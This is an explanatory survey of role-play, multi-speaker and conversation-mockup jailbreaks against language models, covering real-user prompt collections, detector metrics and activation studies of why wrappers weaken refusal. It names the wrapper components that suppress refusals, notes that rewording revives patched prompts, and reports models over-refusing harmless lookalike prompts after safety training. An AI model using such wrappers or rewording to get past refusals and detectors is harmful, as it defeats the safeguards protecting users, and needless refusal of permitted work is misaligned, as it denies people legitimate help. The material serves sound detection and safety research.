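# Role-play and simulated multi-party conversations as jailbreaks, and how detectors try to recognise them

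## What these prompts are and what a detector can look at

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks place the forbidden request inside fiction, by asking the model to speak as a character, write a scene, or carry on a conversation between invented people or machines. Companies that run chatbots and researchers who test them build detectors, which are systems that label a prompt, a reply or a conversation as a likely jailbreak. Detection is difficult because novelists, teachers and teenagers also ask chatbots for characters and dialogue without seeking forbidden content.

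### How a model learns to refuse

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It learns to refuse later, when the developer trains this base model to behave as an assistant. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages that OpenAI uses. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers, and for a plainly dangerous prompt the good answer is a refusal. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grading model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

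How much this helps depends on the method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters to refuse, starting from the base version each time. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a test set that mixes plain requests with several kinds of jailbreak, including role-play. Supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts cut that to 34.3%, and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers cut it to 1.2%. The gains were smaller on 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, another collection, where harmful answers fell from 55.5% to 47.8% with fine-tuning and 21.8% with the pairwise method. Both methods also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. It refused 6.0% of these before training, 59.6% after fine-tuning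 and 34.4% after the pairwise method.

A prompt's wording can affect whether a model answers or refuses. Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts requesting the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic compound. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed how the grader rewards replies. The reward is a reply's safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe reply gets zero however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer still gets some reward.

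A jailbreak deliberately exploits the same sensitivity. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question that a model refuses when asked alone but answers in detail when the jailbreak prompt is added. The added text is the wrapper. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) divides a role-play wrapper into a persona, a scenario and instructions for the response. The model can become less likely to refuse even though the request itself remains fully visible.

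### Four ways to stage a request

The simplest role-play prompt tells the model to answer as one persona, such as a criminal or an AI without rules. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) puts this under "Role Play" in a taxonomy of seven families of jailbreak. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a commercial detector, has a category of the same name.

When a prompt asks for a fictional scene with several speaking characters, the model writes everyone's lines instead of playing one role. The requested information appears in the dialogue as something one character explains to another.

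Simulated-agent prompts work in much the same way, except that the characters are machines. The prompt describes two or more bots, perhaps with job titles and rules of procedure, and asks the model to write their conversation. The result looks more like a log file than a story, which may affect how well a detector recognises it if the detector's training examples of role-play were mostly stories.

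In what Microsoft calls a conversation mockup, the user writes a single message containing made-up turns for both user and assistant, so the assistant appears to have already given replies that it never gave.

A staged conversation is a single prompt that contains, or asks for, dialogue between two or more parties. Scenes, bot exchanges and mockups are all examples. The taxonomy of Giarrusso and colleagues puts stories under "Fictional Framing" and has no separate class for several speakers or for simulated bots, so counts based on it don't distinguish stories with one speaker from stories with several.

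A mockup ought to fail because the model receives markers that a user cannot forge. Before a chat reaches the model, software uses a chat template to turn it into a single stream of tokens, with special marker tokens wherever a turn begins or ends. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that no message can contain these markers, because the software converts any typed imitation into ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore identify the speaker by looking back to the last genuine marker. In practice, models also rely on the style of a passage and on text that resembles a marker, since these shortcuts work almost perfectly on training data in which nobody forges a turn. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that across four model architectures, style determined which role a model assigned to a passage, while the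 genuine tags did not provide a reliable boundary. The attacks that Edelman and colleagues tested were placed in tool outputs such as web pages and imitated the user, whereas someone who writes a mockup is already the user and imitates the assistant. The success rates therefore do not carry over to mockups, though the confusion is presumably of the same kind.

None of the four forms is a real conversation over many turns. A staged conversation arrives all at once, whereas in a real one the user builds on the model's actual replies and can spread a harmful purpose so thinly that no single message shows it. Simulated bots also differ from a system of several models. When a single prompt asks for two bots, one model writes both parts, so there is no second model to object. In the debates of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), by contrast, each agent gets its own prompt, which includes the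 other agents' positions, and answers separately.

### What a detector can read

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) sorts detectors by their input, which can be the prompt, the model's internal signals, or the output. Checking the prompt takes little compute and happens early. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a guard gives each prompt a safety score, then either passes it to the main model or returns a fixed message without running the main model. Checking the prompt is weak against paraphrase, because a reworded prompt can keep its purpose but lose the features the detector relies on.

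A detector that reads the reply has better evidence about harm because it has the text the model produced, but it can act only after the model has written something. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) counts a jailbreak as caught if either the prompt or the reply is flagged. Compared with checking the prompt alone, this rule can't lower the share of jailbreaks caught or the share of false alarms.

Some prompts make sense only with the rest of the chat. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard model, a separate model trained to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. It classifies each prompt by itself, and some of its misses were prompts that look harmless alone but become harmful in a context it wasn't given. It also had to classify fragments of dialogue like "Yes, that is the one", which nobody could classify without the preceding turns.

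The last source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and can detect distinctions that the wording hides. Using one requires access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models seldom give to outsiders, so probes suit a model's own developers and anyone working with open models.

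### Three questions with different answers

Suppose a drama teacher asks a chatbot for a ten-minute school play about two burglars who break into a house and get caught. The request is harmless, but it has the structure of a jailbreak because it asks for a fictional scene with several speaking characters, including criminals. If the model writes the play, that doesn't count as a successful jailbreak, because the teacher wasn't trying to get around any safeguards.

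If the play must have one burglar teach the other a real break-in method in working detail, the form is the same but the request is now harmful. Whether it succeeds depends on the model, which might refuse or might write a burglar whose advice is useless. Asking for the method outright, without the play, is a harmful request with no jailbreak form, and a well-trained model will probably refuse it.

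Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, call the two parts of such a prompt its goal and its framing. They built a set of 6,269 prompts by holding one part fixed and varying the other, so the same framing, such as a film script, can appear with a harmless or a harmful goal. Their detector uses activations to score the framing rather than the goal. It measures how far a prompt's framing lies from that of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags anything past the 95th percentile, so it will wrongly flag roughly one harmless prompt in twenty. Whether it flags the burglary play presumably depends on how much drama the harmless sample contained.

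Training labels can unintentionally blur the question of whether a prompt uses role-play with the question of whether it is harmful. The guard model of Zaratiana and colleagues has separate outputs for prompt safety, reply safety, refusal and jailbreak strategy. One strategy is "Roleplay Bypass", which covers personas or scenarios adopted to get answers the model would otherwise refuse. GPT-4.1 assigned the strategy labels in the training data, but only to prompts already marked unsafe, and every safe prompt got the label "benign" by default. The guard therefore never trained on a harmless prompt with a role-play label, so its strategy output partly reflects whether a prompt is harmful. It wrongly flagged a harmless prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions and act as a marketer, and it missed harmful requests inside long pieces of fiction.

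Early studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply did not open with a stock refusal phrase. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also requires the reply to contain harmful content, bear on what the attacker wanted, and give detailed and accurate guidance. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that classifiers for toxic language don't capture this, because a reply can be full of offensive words without answering the request, as when a stage burglar swears and threatens, while a dangerous answer can be written in neutral prose.

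Predicting a jailbreak's success before the model replies is harder still. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 dialogues in which a jailbreak had worked and asked whether the user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of them, and 78.0% with the taxonomy in its instructions. They then withheld only the assistant's last reply and asked which techniques were about to work. Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 identified on average about a quarter of the correct labels for the broad families.

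### Counting catches and false alarms

*CT0* (2026) presents a language model for cybersecurity. Its fast screening component labelled 510 prompts from WildJailbreak, and the resulting counts can be used to define the usual measures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 264 | 36 | 300 |
| Harmless prompts | 13 | 197 | 210 |

The detection rate is the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags, here 264 out of 300, or 88.0%. Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags, here 13 out of 210, or 6.2%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks, here 264 out of 277, or 95.3%. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 91.5% here.

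Precision depends heavily on how common jailbreaks are, and in this sample they are the majority. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak and both rates stayed the same, then out of 100,000 prompts the detector would flag 88 of the 100 jailbreaks and about 6,180 harmless prompts. Precision would drop to 1.4%. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false positives, since the harmless prompts in this test imitate the style of jailbreaks, but precision would certainly still fall as jailbreaks became rarer. Giarrusso and colleagues treat low precision as the lesser fault because it only blocks harmless prompts, but in this example the detector would wrongly flag about seventy prompts for every jailbreak it caught. Their own test of attempts contained no harmless dialogues, so it gives no false positive rate, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on it.

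Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a prompt is flagged. On a larger WildJailbreak set of 2,000 jailbreaks and 210 harmless prompts, the *CT0* screen caught 88.9% of jailbreaks at one threshold, with 6.7% false positives. A lower threshold caught 95.5% and raised false positives to 16.2%. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen jailbreak a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The screen's AUC was 0.966, even though it flagged about a sixth of the harmless prompts at the lower threshold.

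The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. *GuardrailAgent* reports false positive rates between 0.1% and 2.2% for four detectors on its own harmless set. These rates can't be meaningfully compared with the 6.2% figure because the detectors and prompts both differ. Coverage, the share of all real forms of jailbreak that a detector catches, is even harder to measure because it includes forms absent from the training data, and a test set contains only the forms someone thought to include.

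## What collections of real users' prompts show

Researchers study which kinds of jailbreak people use by collecting prompts from public forums, where people post jailbreaks for others to copy, and from logs of ordinary chats. Role-play is common in both sources, but neither gives a reliable count of prompts with several speakers.

### Prompts shared in public

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat service Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They classified most prompts by whether the poster had tagged them as jailbreaks or posted them in a jailbreak forum, and counted 1,405 jailbreaks, or 9.3% of the total. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks. The prompts came from places where people share them, some devoted to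 jailbreaks, so the 9.3% doesn't measure how common jailbreaks are in everyday use.

The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by counting the character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other one, linking the pairs that were similar enough, and running an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. The algorithm found 131 groups. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and the researchers named and studied the eleven larger ones.

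The earliest and most widespread group, "Basic", uses a single persona. It includes the original "Do Anything Now" prompt and its close variants, in which users tell ChatGPT to become another character and repeatedly state that this character has no rules. In the "Virtualization" group, users set up a fictional world and put the rest of the attack inside it, while in "Narrative" they request answers told as a story. Only "Opposite" is defined by two contrasting speakers. The model writes both parts, with one role answering normally and the other contradicting it.

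This method groups prompts by wording, so it finds copies of a popular prompt well but often misses prompts that share only an idea. If two people each invented a scene with two bots, their prompts would probably land in different groups, perhaps among the 120 small ones that the researchers didn't name. The size of the "Opposite" group therefore doesn't show how many prompts had two speakers.

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 jailbreak prompts written by real users, read them and sorted them by hand into five categories. Two coders agreed closely on the sorting. The researchers also tried the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, a Google model of the time, and recorded how often the reply was anything other than a refusal.

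| Category | Prompts | Share | Replies that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating another AI model | 218 | 49% | 27% |
| Role play (a persona or an imagined scenario) | 141 | 31% | 24% |
| Dictating the form of the answer | 42 | 9% | 20% |
| Mixed strategies | 37 | 8% | 29% |
| Disguising the purpose | 10 | 2% | 21% |

An imaginary AI without rules is also a character, so the first two rows both count as role-play under the definition used here. Together they make up 80% of the collection. Role-play is probably less varied than that figure suggests, because Yu and colleagues removed duplicates but deliberately kept every modified version of well-known prompts such as "Do Anything Now", so one popular persona could count many times. They also dropped prompts that forum users had voted down. The differences in the last column are small, and the measure of success was generous,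 since any reply that wasn't a refusal counted, even a vague or useless one.

Staged conversations appear in at least two of these categories. The coders' examples of imagined scenarios include a dialogue between film characters planning a crime, and their example of a mixed strategy includes a simulated AI talking with its creator. The coders had no separate code for the number of speakers.

### What the moderation tools of 2023 caught

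Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven large groups and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred its models from answering. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions when asked directly and 68.5% with a jailbreak added. The increase was much larger for questions about illegal activity, from 5.3% to 51.7%.

The researchers then added three outside safeguards. OpenAI's moderation service checked the reply for categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. A model from OpenChatKit, an open-source project, checked both the question and the reply. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, used a second language model to check whether the prompt broke the rules before letting it through. The safeguards reduced the success rate of 68.5% by 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points respectively, so the best of the three stopped about one in eight of the jailbreaks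 that would otherwise have succeeded.

Part of this failure came from questions about legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which a classifier for violence and hate isn't designed to flag. But OpenAI's service also did poorly on subjects it was designed to catch. It stopped about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks that asked for hate speech and a third of those about physical harm. It did better against the single most effective prompt, stopping 43%.

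The tone of the replies may explain some of the misses. Shen and colleagues scored the replies for toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language. More than 13% of replies to "Opposite" prompts counted as toxic, as did more than 22% in a group whose prompts demanded profanity, compared with 0.01% in the "Basic" group. A tool that looks for abusive language would let nearly all the "Basic" replies pass.

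Jailbreaks can be hard to detect from the prompt alone because many resemble harmless role-play. When the researchers mapped all 15,140 prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to a region of ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. Many of these ordinary prompts also asked ChatGPT to play a character. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the other prompts, but length alone would be a crude signal because an elaborate game or story can also need a long prompt.

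### Tactics mined from chat logs

People post jailbreak prompts when they are proud of them or want help with them, but chat logs also include attempts that nobody thought worth sharing. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, used two such logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

The team started with single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged either the prompt or the reply. They ran each prompt through Tulu2-7B, a small open model with light safety training, and kept only those that drew a harmful answer. That left 16,854 prompts, about one for every hundred conversations in the two logs. The true rate of jailbreaks could be higher, because the filter discarded longer conversations and anything the moderation service missed. It could also be lower, because the filter may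 have kept some blunt requests that Tulu2-7B answered without needing a jailbreak.

Next, the researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. They used GPT-4 to analyse the rest, identifying the underlying request in each prompt, the known tactics it used, and any new tactics the list didn't cover. This produced 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt. Many were the same idea in different words, so the team grouped them into 5,688 clusters by how similar their definitions were.

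The paper names eight common themes among the tactics, beginning with role play, coded language and fictional character. The list also includes "detailed character" and "rule breaking". Fiction therefore ranks near the top in private chats, as it does in public forums. The themes come from a word cloud of the tactics, so they don't show what share of prompts use role-play. No single tactic dominates, and even the twenty largest clusters together make up only a small fraction of the total.

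The average prompt contains six tactics, so a persona usually appears with others, such as an order never to refuse or a fixed format for the answer. In the paper's analysis of which tactics occur together, the less common ones often appeared with a few dominant ones, including fictional justifications and the assignment of a sexual character. A successful prompt with a persona usually has several other features that might explain its success, which makes it harder to claim that role-play itself works.

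The figure of 5,688 clusters needs some caution because some of them overlap. One prompt could easily fit all three of "creating a fictional scenario to bypass the AI's policy", "roleplay as a rule-breaking entity" and "assigning multiple identities to the model". Another cluster includes directly telling the model to produce harmful content, which barely counts as a tactic. The paper also concludes that the logs are more diverse than a set of 666 "Do Anything Now" prompts, in which it found 510 clusters. The comparison doesn't settle this, though it may well be true, because the logs supplied 25 times as many prompts but only 11 times as many clusters.

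For role-play, the first filter matters more. It relied on OpenAI's moderation service, which missed most successful jailbreaks in tests by Shen and colleagues. Politely worded personas that drew polite answers were the most likely to go unflagged and be left out of the data. Sexual role-play was probably easier to flag, which may be one reason it is so common among the tactics.

### How the WildJailbreak dataset was built

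The same team used the mined tactics to write WildJailbreak, a four-part set of about 262,000 prompts paired with responses, for training models to refuse.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Requests in the form of a jailbreak | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the direct requests. The harmful ones cover 13 categories of risk, and the harmless ones use alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects without asking for anything dangerous. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, then made the jailbreaks by rewriting direct harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each. Two filters removed rewrites that had drifted off the subject or lost their harmful content. The same process, applied to harmless requests, produced harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. One published example uses imaginary rules and a code language to ask why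 left-handed people might face bias at work.

These lookalikes made a large difference in training. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on general examples mixed with different parts of WildJailbreak, then tested it on held-out prompts from the same source. When trained on all four parts, the model gave harmful answers to 1.7% of the jailbreaks and refused 1.6% of the lookalikes. When the team left out the harmless parts, harmful answers fell to 0.2%, but the model refused 54.4% of the lookalikes. It had evidently learned to refuse prompts largely because of their form. A detector trained only on jailbreaks and plain questions could easily learn to do the same.

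The lookalikes still differ from ordinary fiction because they use jailbreak tactics to ask an innocent question, whereas a novelist asking for a scene between two smugglers has no reason to use such tactics. A low false positive rate on the lookalikes is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a detector would treat the novelist's request.

Some WildJailbreak prompts feature two bots. The team's 35 handwritten tactics include contrasting a well-behaved bot with a bad one, placing the request inside a conversation, and turning it into a play script. The models that rewrote the prompts received tactics at random, so these forms should appear in the dataset. Its four labels record whether a prompt is direct or disguised and whether it is harmful, but not how many characters speak, so they can't be used to count two-bot prompts. Even an exact count would be weak evidence about real users, because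 random sampling determined the mix of tactics.

### Counting personas and counting speakers

The collections agree that role-play is common, but they can't be combined into a single rate, partly because they draw on different people. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, and found that they did it mostly for fun and out of curiosity. Their prompts may differ from those of someone who wants a working answer and tells nobody. In the forums that Shen and colleagues studied, 79% of the accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, while one Discord user refined and posted 36.

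Contest rules can also skew which jailbreaks a dataset contains. Inie and colleagues point to HackAPrompt, a competition that produced a large public dataset of jailbreaks. Entrants nearly always had to make the model print one fixed sentence, which may have shaped the strategies they chose. People have less reason to write a fictional scene to get a set phrase than to get an explanation.

The labelling is as much of a problem as the sampling. Yu and colleagues put each prompt in one category, with a mixed category for those that didn't fit, whereas *WILDTEAMING at Scale* labels each prompt with every tactic GPT-4 can find in it. A prompt that simulates an AI in a fictional world would be counted once, as mixed, in the first scheme, but might be counted under half a dozen tactics in the second. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by wording, so similar prompts could end up in "Basic" or "Virtualization"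 depending on whose text their writers had copied.

None of the three schemes classifies prompts by the number of speakers. A scene between two criminals can count as an imagined scenario, a simulated conversation or a fictional justification, and the same labels also cover scenes with one speaker. Two-speaker prompts appear in both the forums and the logs, so staged conversations do occur in real use, but how common they are compared with single personas is unknown. Finding out would require going back through the prompts and counting the speakers.

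### Whether the prompts still work

Shen and colleagues tested their jailbreaks on three successive versions of GPT-3.5 and found that they worked far less often on the last, from November 2023. Prompts from the large groups succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. For prompts from the smaller groups, the rate fell from 64.4% to 16.2%.

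OpenAI seems to have taught the system to recognise the wrappers. The success rate for the same questions asked directly hardly changed, from 41.0% to 41.6%, so the model had not become stricter in general. The November version also refused to do a harmless sum when the researchers put it inside jailbreaks that had stopped working. This protection was fairly brittle. Light rewording raised the average success rate back to between 27% and 39%, and the best prompt from the smaller groups still worked 87% of the time.

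A much larger study measured toxic language rather than compliance with jailbreaks, so the steady progress it appears to show may not be progress against them. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, including the two chat logs used to build WildJailbreak. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a classifier found both the user's and the assistant's words toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's were. By this measure, 1.6% of the conversations were successes and 3.3% were failures. In WildChat, the only large log with dates spanning a long period, users' toxicity stayed about the same, while the assistant's dropped in June 2023 and largely stayed down. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5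 and GPT-4.

GPT-3.5 also received an update in June 2023, which left jailbreaks almost as effective as before in tests by Shen and colleagues. The two results are compatible if the update made the assistant less abusive but not much better at resisting personas. A measure based on toxicity would miss most of the "Basic" group, whose replies were almost never toxic. It would also count a user as a successful jailbreaker if they swore at a chatbot and it swore back.

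The same problem weakens the study's main conclusion, that jailbreaks are no more complex than normal conversations and that users seem to have reached a ceiling. The study found mostly negligible differences across a dozen measures of vocabulary, predictability and structure. But if the "normal" conversations include politely worded role-play, the comparison is largely between rude messages and everything else. One of the few differences was that successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer, which fits what Shen and colleagues found in the forums.

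In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attacks shared online between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine newer commercial models. In some model families, more capable models were more vulnerable. The attacks transferred between models only to a limited extent, and psychological attacks were significantly more effective than technical ones. Gasmi and colleagues class role-play and narrative framing as psychological manipulation, so fiction was probably among the more effective approaches, but the category is too broad to give a rate for fiction alone.

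Publicly shared prompts are the easiest for companies to defend against. Inie and colleagues report that model developers used the public lists of jailbreaks, and Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection. Tests that use shared prompts may therefore understate how well private or new ones work. The *PrompTrend* tests also predate the models on sale in late 2026, and they do not show how often a newly written fictional scene, with no other tactic, would get past those models.

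## Laboratory experiments on why role-play weakens refusal

Real jailbreaks usually combine personas with other tactics, so collected prompts can't show how much role-play itself contributes. To isolate its effect, researchers keep the harmful request fixed and change one part of the surrounding prompt at a time. They examine the model's activations as well as its replies.

### An explanation from 2023

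Most later work starts from an explanation researchers proposed in 2023, after the first wave of jailbreaks against ChatGPT. They described two ways safety training can fail, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Chat models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these objectives usually don't conflict. A role-play prompt turns them into competing objectives by setting an ordinary-looking task, such as staying in character, that the model can complete only by answering the harmful request. Some developers train models specifically to play roles, which may make the conflict stronger.

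Mismatched generalisation is a gap in what safety training covers. A model learns to write plays, reports and log files from a vast amount of text, but its safety training uses far less and may include few refusals in those forms. Nguyen and colleagues' results fit this idea, since fine-tuning reduced harmful answers much less on a set made up entirely of jailbreaks than on one that also included plain requests. The 2023 researchers also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because safety training has to keep pace with what a model can do.

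Both ideas leave open what happens to the request inside the model. The wrapper might disguise the request so well that the model processes it like a harmless one. Or the model's activations might still represent the harm, but with less effect on the reply. A probe can detect the harm only in the second case.

### Taking a wrapper apart

In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two widely used test sets, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each by hand. Each counterpart keeps the topic, grammatical form and kind of answer requested, but drops the harmful goal. For example, a request for a way to force a window lock might be paired with a request for a way to fit one.

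They then put the requests into four wrappers, each with a professional persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the test set. With a wrapper, the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%. Qwen3 refused 99.4% of the AdvBench requests without a wrapper and none of them under any of the four wrappers.

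This comparison has two weaknesses. For Llama and the Qwen models, the plain prompts came with a short system message (a general instruction placed before the conversation) and the wrapped prompts did not, so the wrapper was not the only difference. For three of the models, a program identified refusals by matching stock phrases, and it seems to have missed many of Gemma's. It counted 52.7% of Gemma's replies to plain AdvBench requests as refusals, while a language model that judged new replies to about half of those requests counted 98.8%.

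A second experiment avoided both problems. It treated the system message the same way throughout, and used language models as judges. These sorted replies into refusals, harmful answers and everything else, counting even partial help towards a harmful goal as a harmful answer. The researchers tested 457 requests with every combination of the three parts. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

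| Parts of the wrapper present | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
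| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Each part of the wrapper has a modest effect alone. The persona raises the rate of harmful answers by about 4 percentage points, the scenario by about 5 and the closing instructions by 12.5. The complete wrapper raises it by 66 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

A persona alone explains very little of these wrappers' effect, although it adds much more when other parts are present. The closing instructions have the largest effect alone, and they aren't especially fictional, since any demanding prompt might set out a task and a format. This fits the idea of competing objectives, in which more instructions to follow give the model more reasons to answer. It also suggests that a detector that looks only for a persona relies on the part with the least effect on its own.

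The parts reinforce one another only in some combinations. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points, far more than adding it to a plain request. When the prompt also included a persona, the scenario and closing instructions no longer strengthened each other, perhaps because harmful answers were already so common that they had less room to increase.

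The labels also leave some doubt about how strongly the parts interact. The judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies in this experiment as uncertain, and had labelled most of those harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the worst case, in which all the uncertain and "other" labels were wrong in the least favourable way. Adding either the scenario or the closing instructions to the other would still increase harmful answers, but the evidence that they reinforce each other could disappear. Errors that one-sided are unlikely, so the two probably do reinforce each other, though the size of that effect is known less precisely than it was reported.

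Prompts with similar refusal rates can differ in how often they produce harmful answers. The models refused 23.6% of the time when the scenario came with a persona and 23.7% when it came with closing instructions, but they gave harmful answers 50.5% and 65.8% of the time.

### Where the sign of harm fades

To see what the wrapper changes inside a model, Chowdhury and colleagues compared the model's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. A hidden state is the list of a few thousand numbers that represents a token after each of the model's layers. The researchers averaged these states over the tokens of the harmful requests, did the same for their harmless counterparts, and subtracted one average from the other. Since the paired requests share a topic and form, the difference should mostly reflect whether a request is harmful.

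They repeated this at the few chat-template tokens that come just before the model begins its answer. By then the model has processed the whole prompt, including the closing instructions.

Each difference is a vector. Let r be the difference for plain prompts and δ the difference for wrapped ones. The researchers measured how much of r survives in δ with a projection score:

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

The numerator is the inner product, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. The denominator is the squared length of r. The score is 1 if the wrapper leaves the difference unchanged and 0 if nothing remains in the original direction.

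If the vectors had only two entries, with r = (4, 0) and δ = (0.4, 0.3), the inner product would be 4 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.3 = 1.6 and the squared length of r would be 16. This gives ρ = 1.6 / 16 = 0.1, which means that only a tenth of the original difference remains in its original direction.

A low score can mean that the difference has shrunk, changed direction, or both. In the example, δ has length 0.5 and r has length 4, so the difference has shrunk to an eighth of its size. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so they still point in roughly the same direction. Multiplying 0.125 by 0.8 gives 0.1 again, and most of the loss comes from shrinking.

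The researchers kept only requests that a model refused without a wrapper, then split them by whether the wrapper removed the refusal. The table gives the range of average scores across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 in the last quarter of each model's layers.

| | At the request | At the start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, refusal kept | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
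| HarmBench, refusal lost | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, refusal kept | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

Role-play leaves most of the difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests intact at the request itself, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. Much less of the difference remains at the start of the answer, and the least remains when the model complies. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation, the "relay" being the proposed link between the representation of harm and the decision to refuse. Qwen3 shows the same drop, but it never refused a request wrapped in role-play in this experiment, so there are no failed jailbreaks to compare with the successful ones.

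Most of the loss in the real models also comes from the difference shrinking. On AdvBench, the difference kept 88% to 99% of its original length at the request in the three models, but only 17% to 29% at the start of the answer. Its direction also changed, but that change differed less consistently between requests that lost their refusal and those that kept it.

These measurements count against the idea that the wrapper simply disguises the request, but part of the contrast comes from how the models work. They process text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request can't change the hidden states at the request or lower the score there. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request, so they could do both.

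The score at the start of the answer is also ambiguous. Without a wrapper, the model is about to refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one, so r probably includes the decision to refuse as well as information about harm. When the wrapper leads the model to answer both requests, the part of the difference due to that decision would disappear anyway. A low score could therefore partly result from the decision to answer, rather than cause it.

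Some groups of kept refusals were very small because the wrappers seldom failed. With one wrapper, Qwen2.5 still refused only two AdvBench requests. To check whether this affected the result, Chowdhury and colleagues left out wrappers with fewer than 20 kept refusals and used the same r for both groups. The gap at the start of the answer remained in all three models.

The results are encouraging for detectors that read internal activations, since the activations at the request still seem to carry information about harm even when the model complies. But the scores are averages over hundreds of requests, so they don't show how accurately a probe could classify a single prompt.

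### Restoring refusal and what it costs

To test whether the hidden states at the start of the answer affect refusal, the researchers changed them without changing the prompt. They calculated r − δ, the part of the difference that the wrapper had removed, and added it to one layer's hidden states just before the model began to answer.

With the best settings, the edit made Llama refuse 100% of the requests that it had answered under each of the four wrappers, on both test sets. Gemma refused between 76% and 100%, and Qwen2.5 between 71% and 100%. Results for Qwen3 were erratic, and on AdvBench the edit raised its refusal rate by 100 percentage points for one wrapper and by 0.2 for another.
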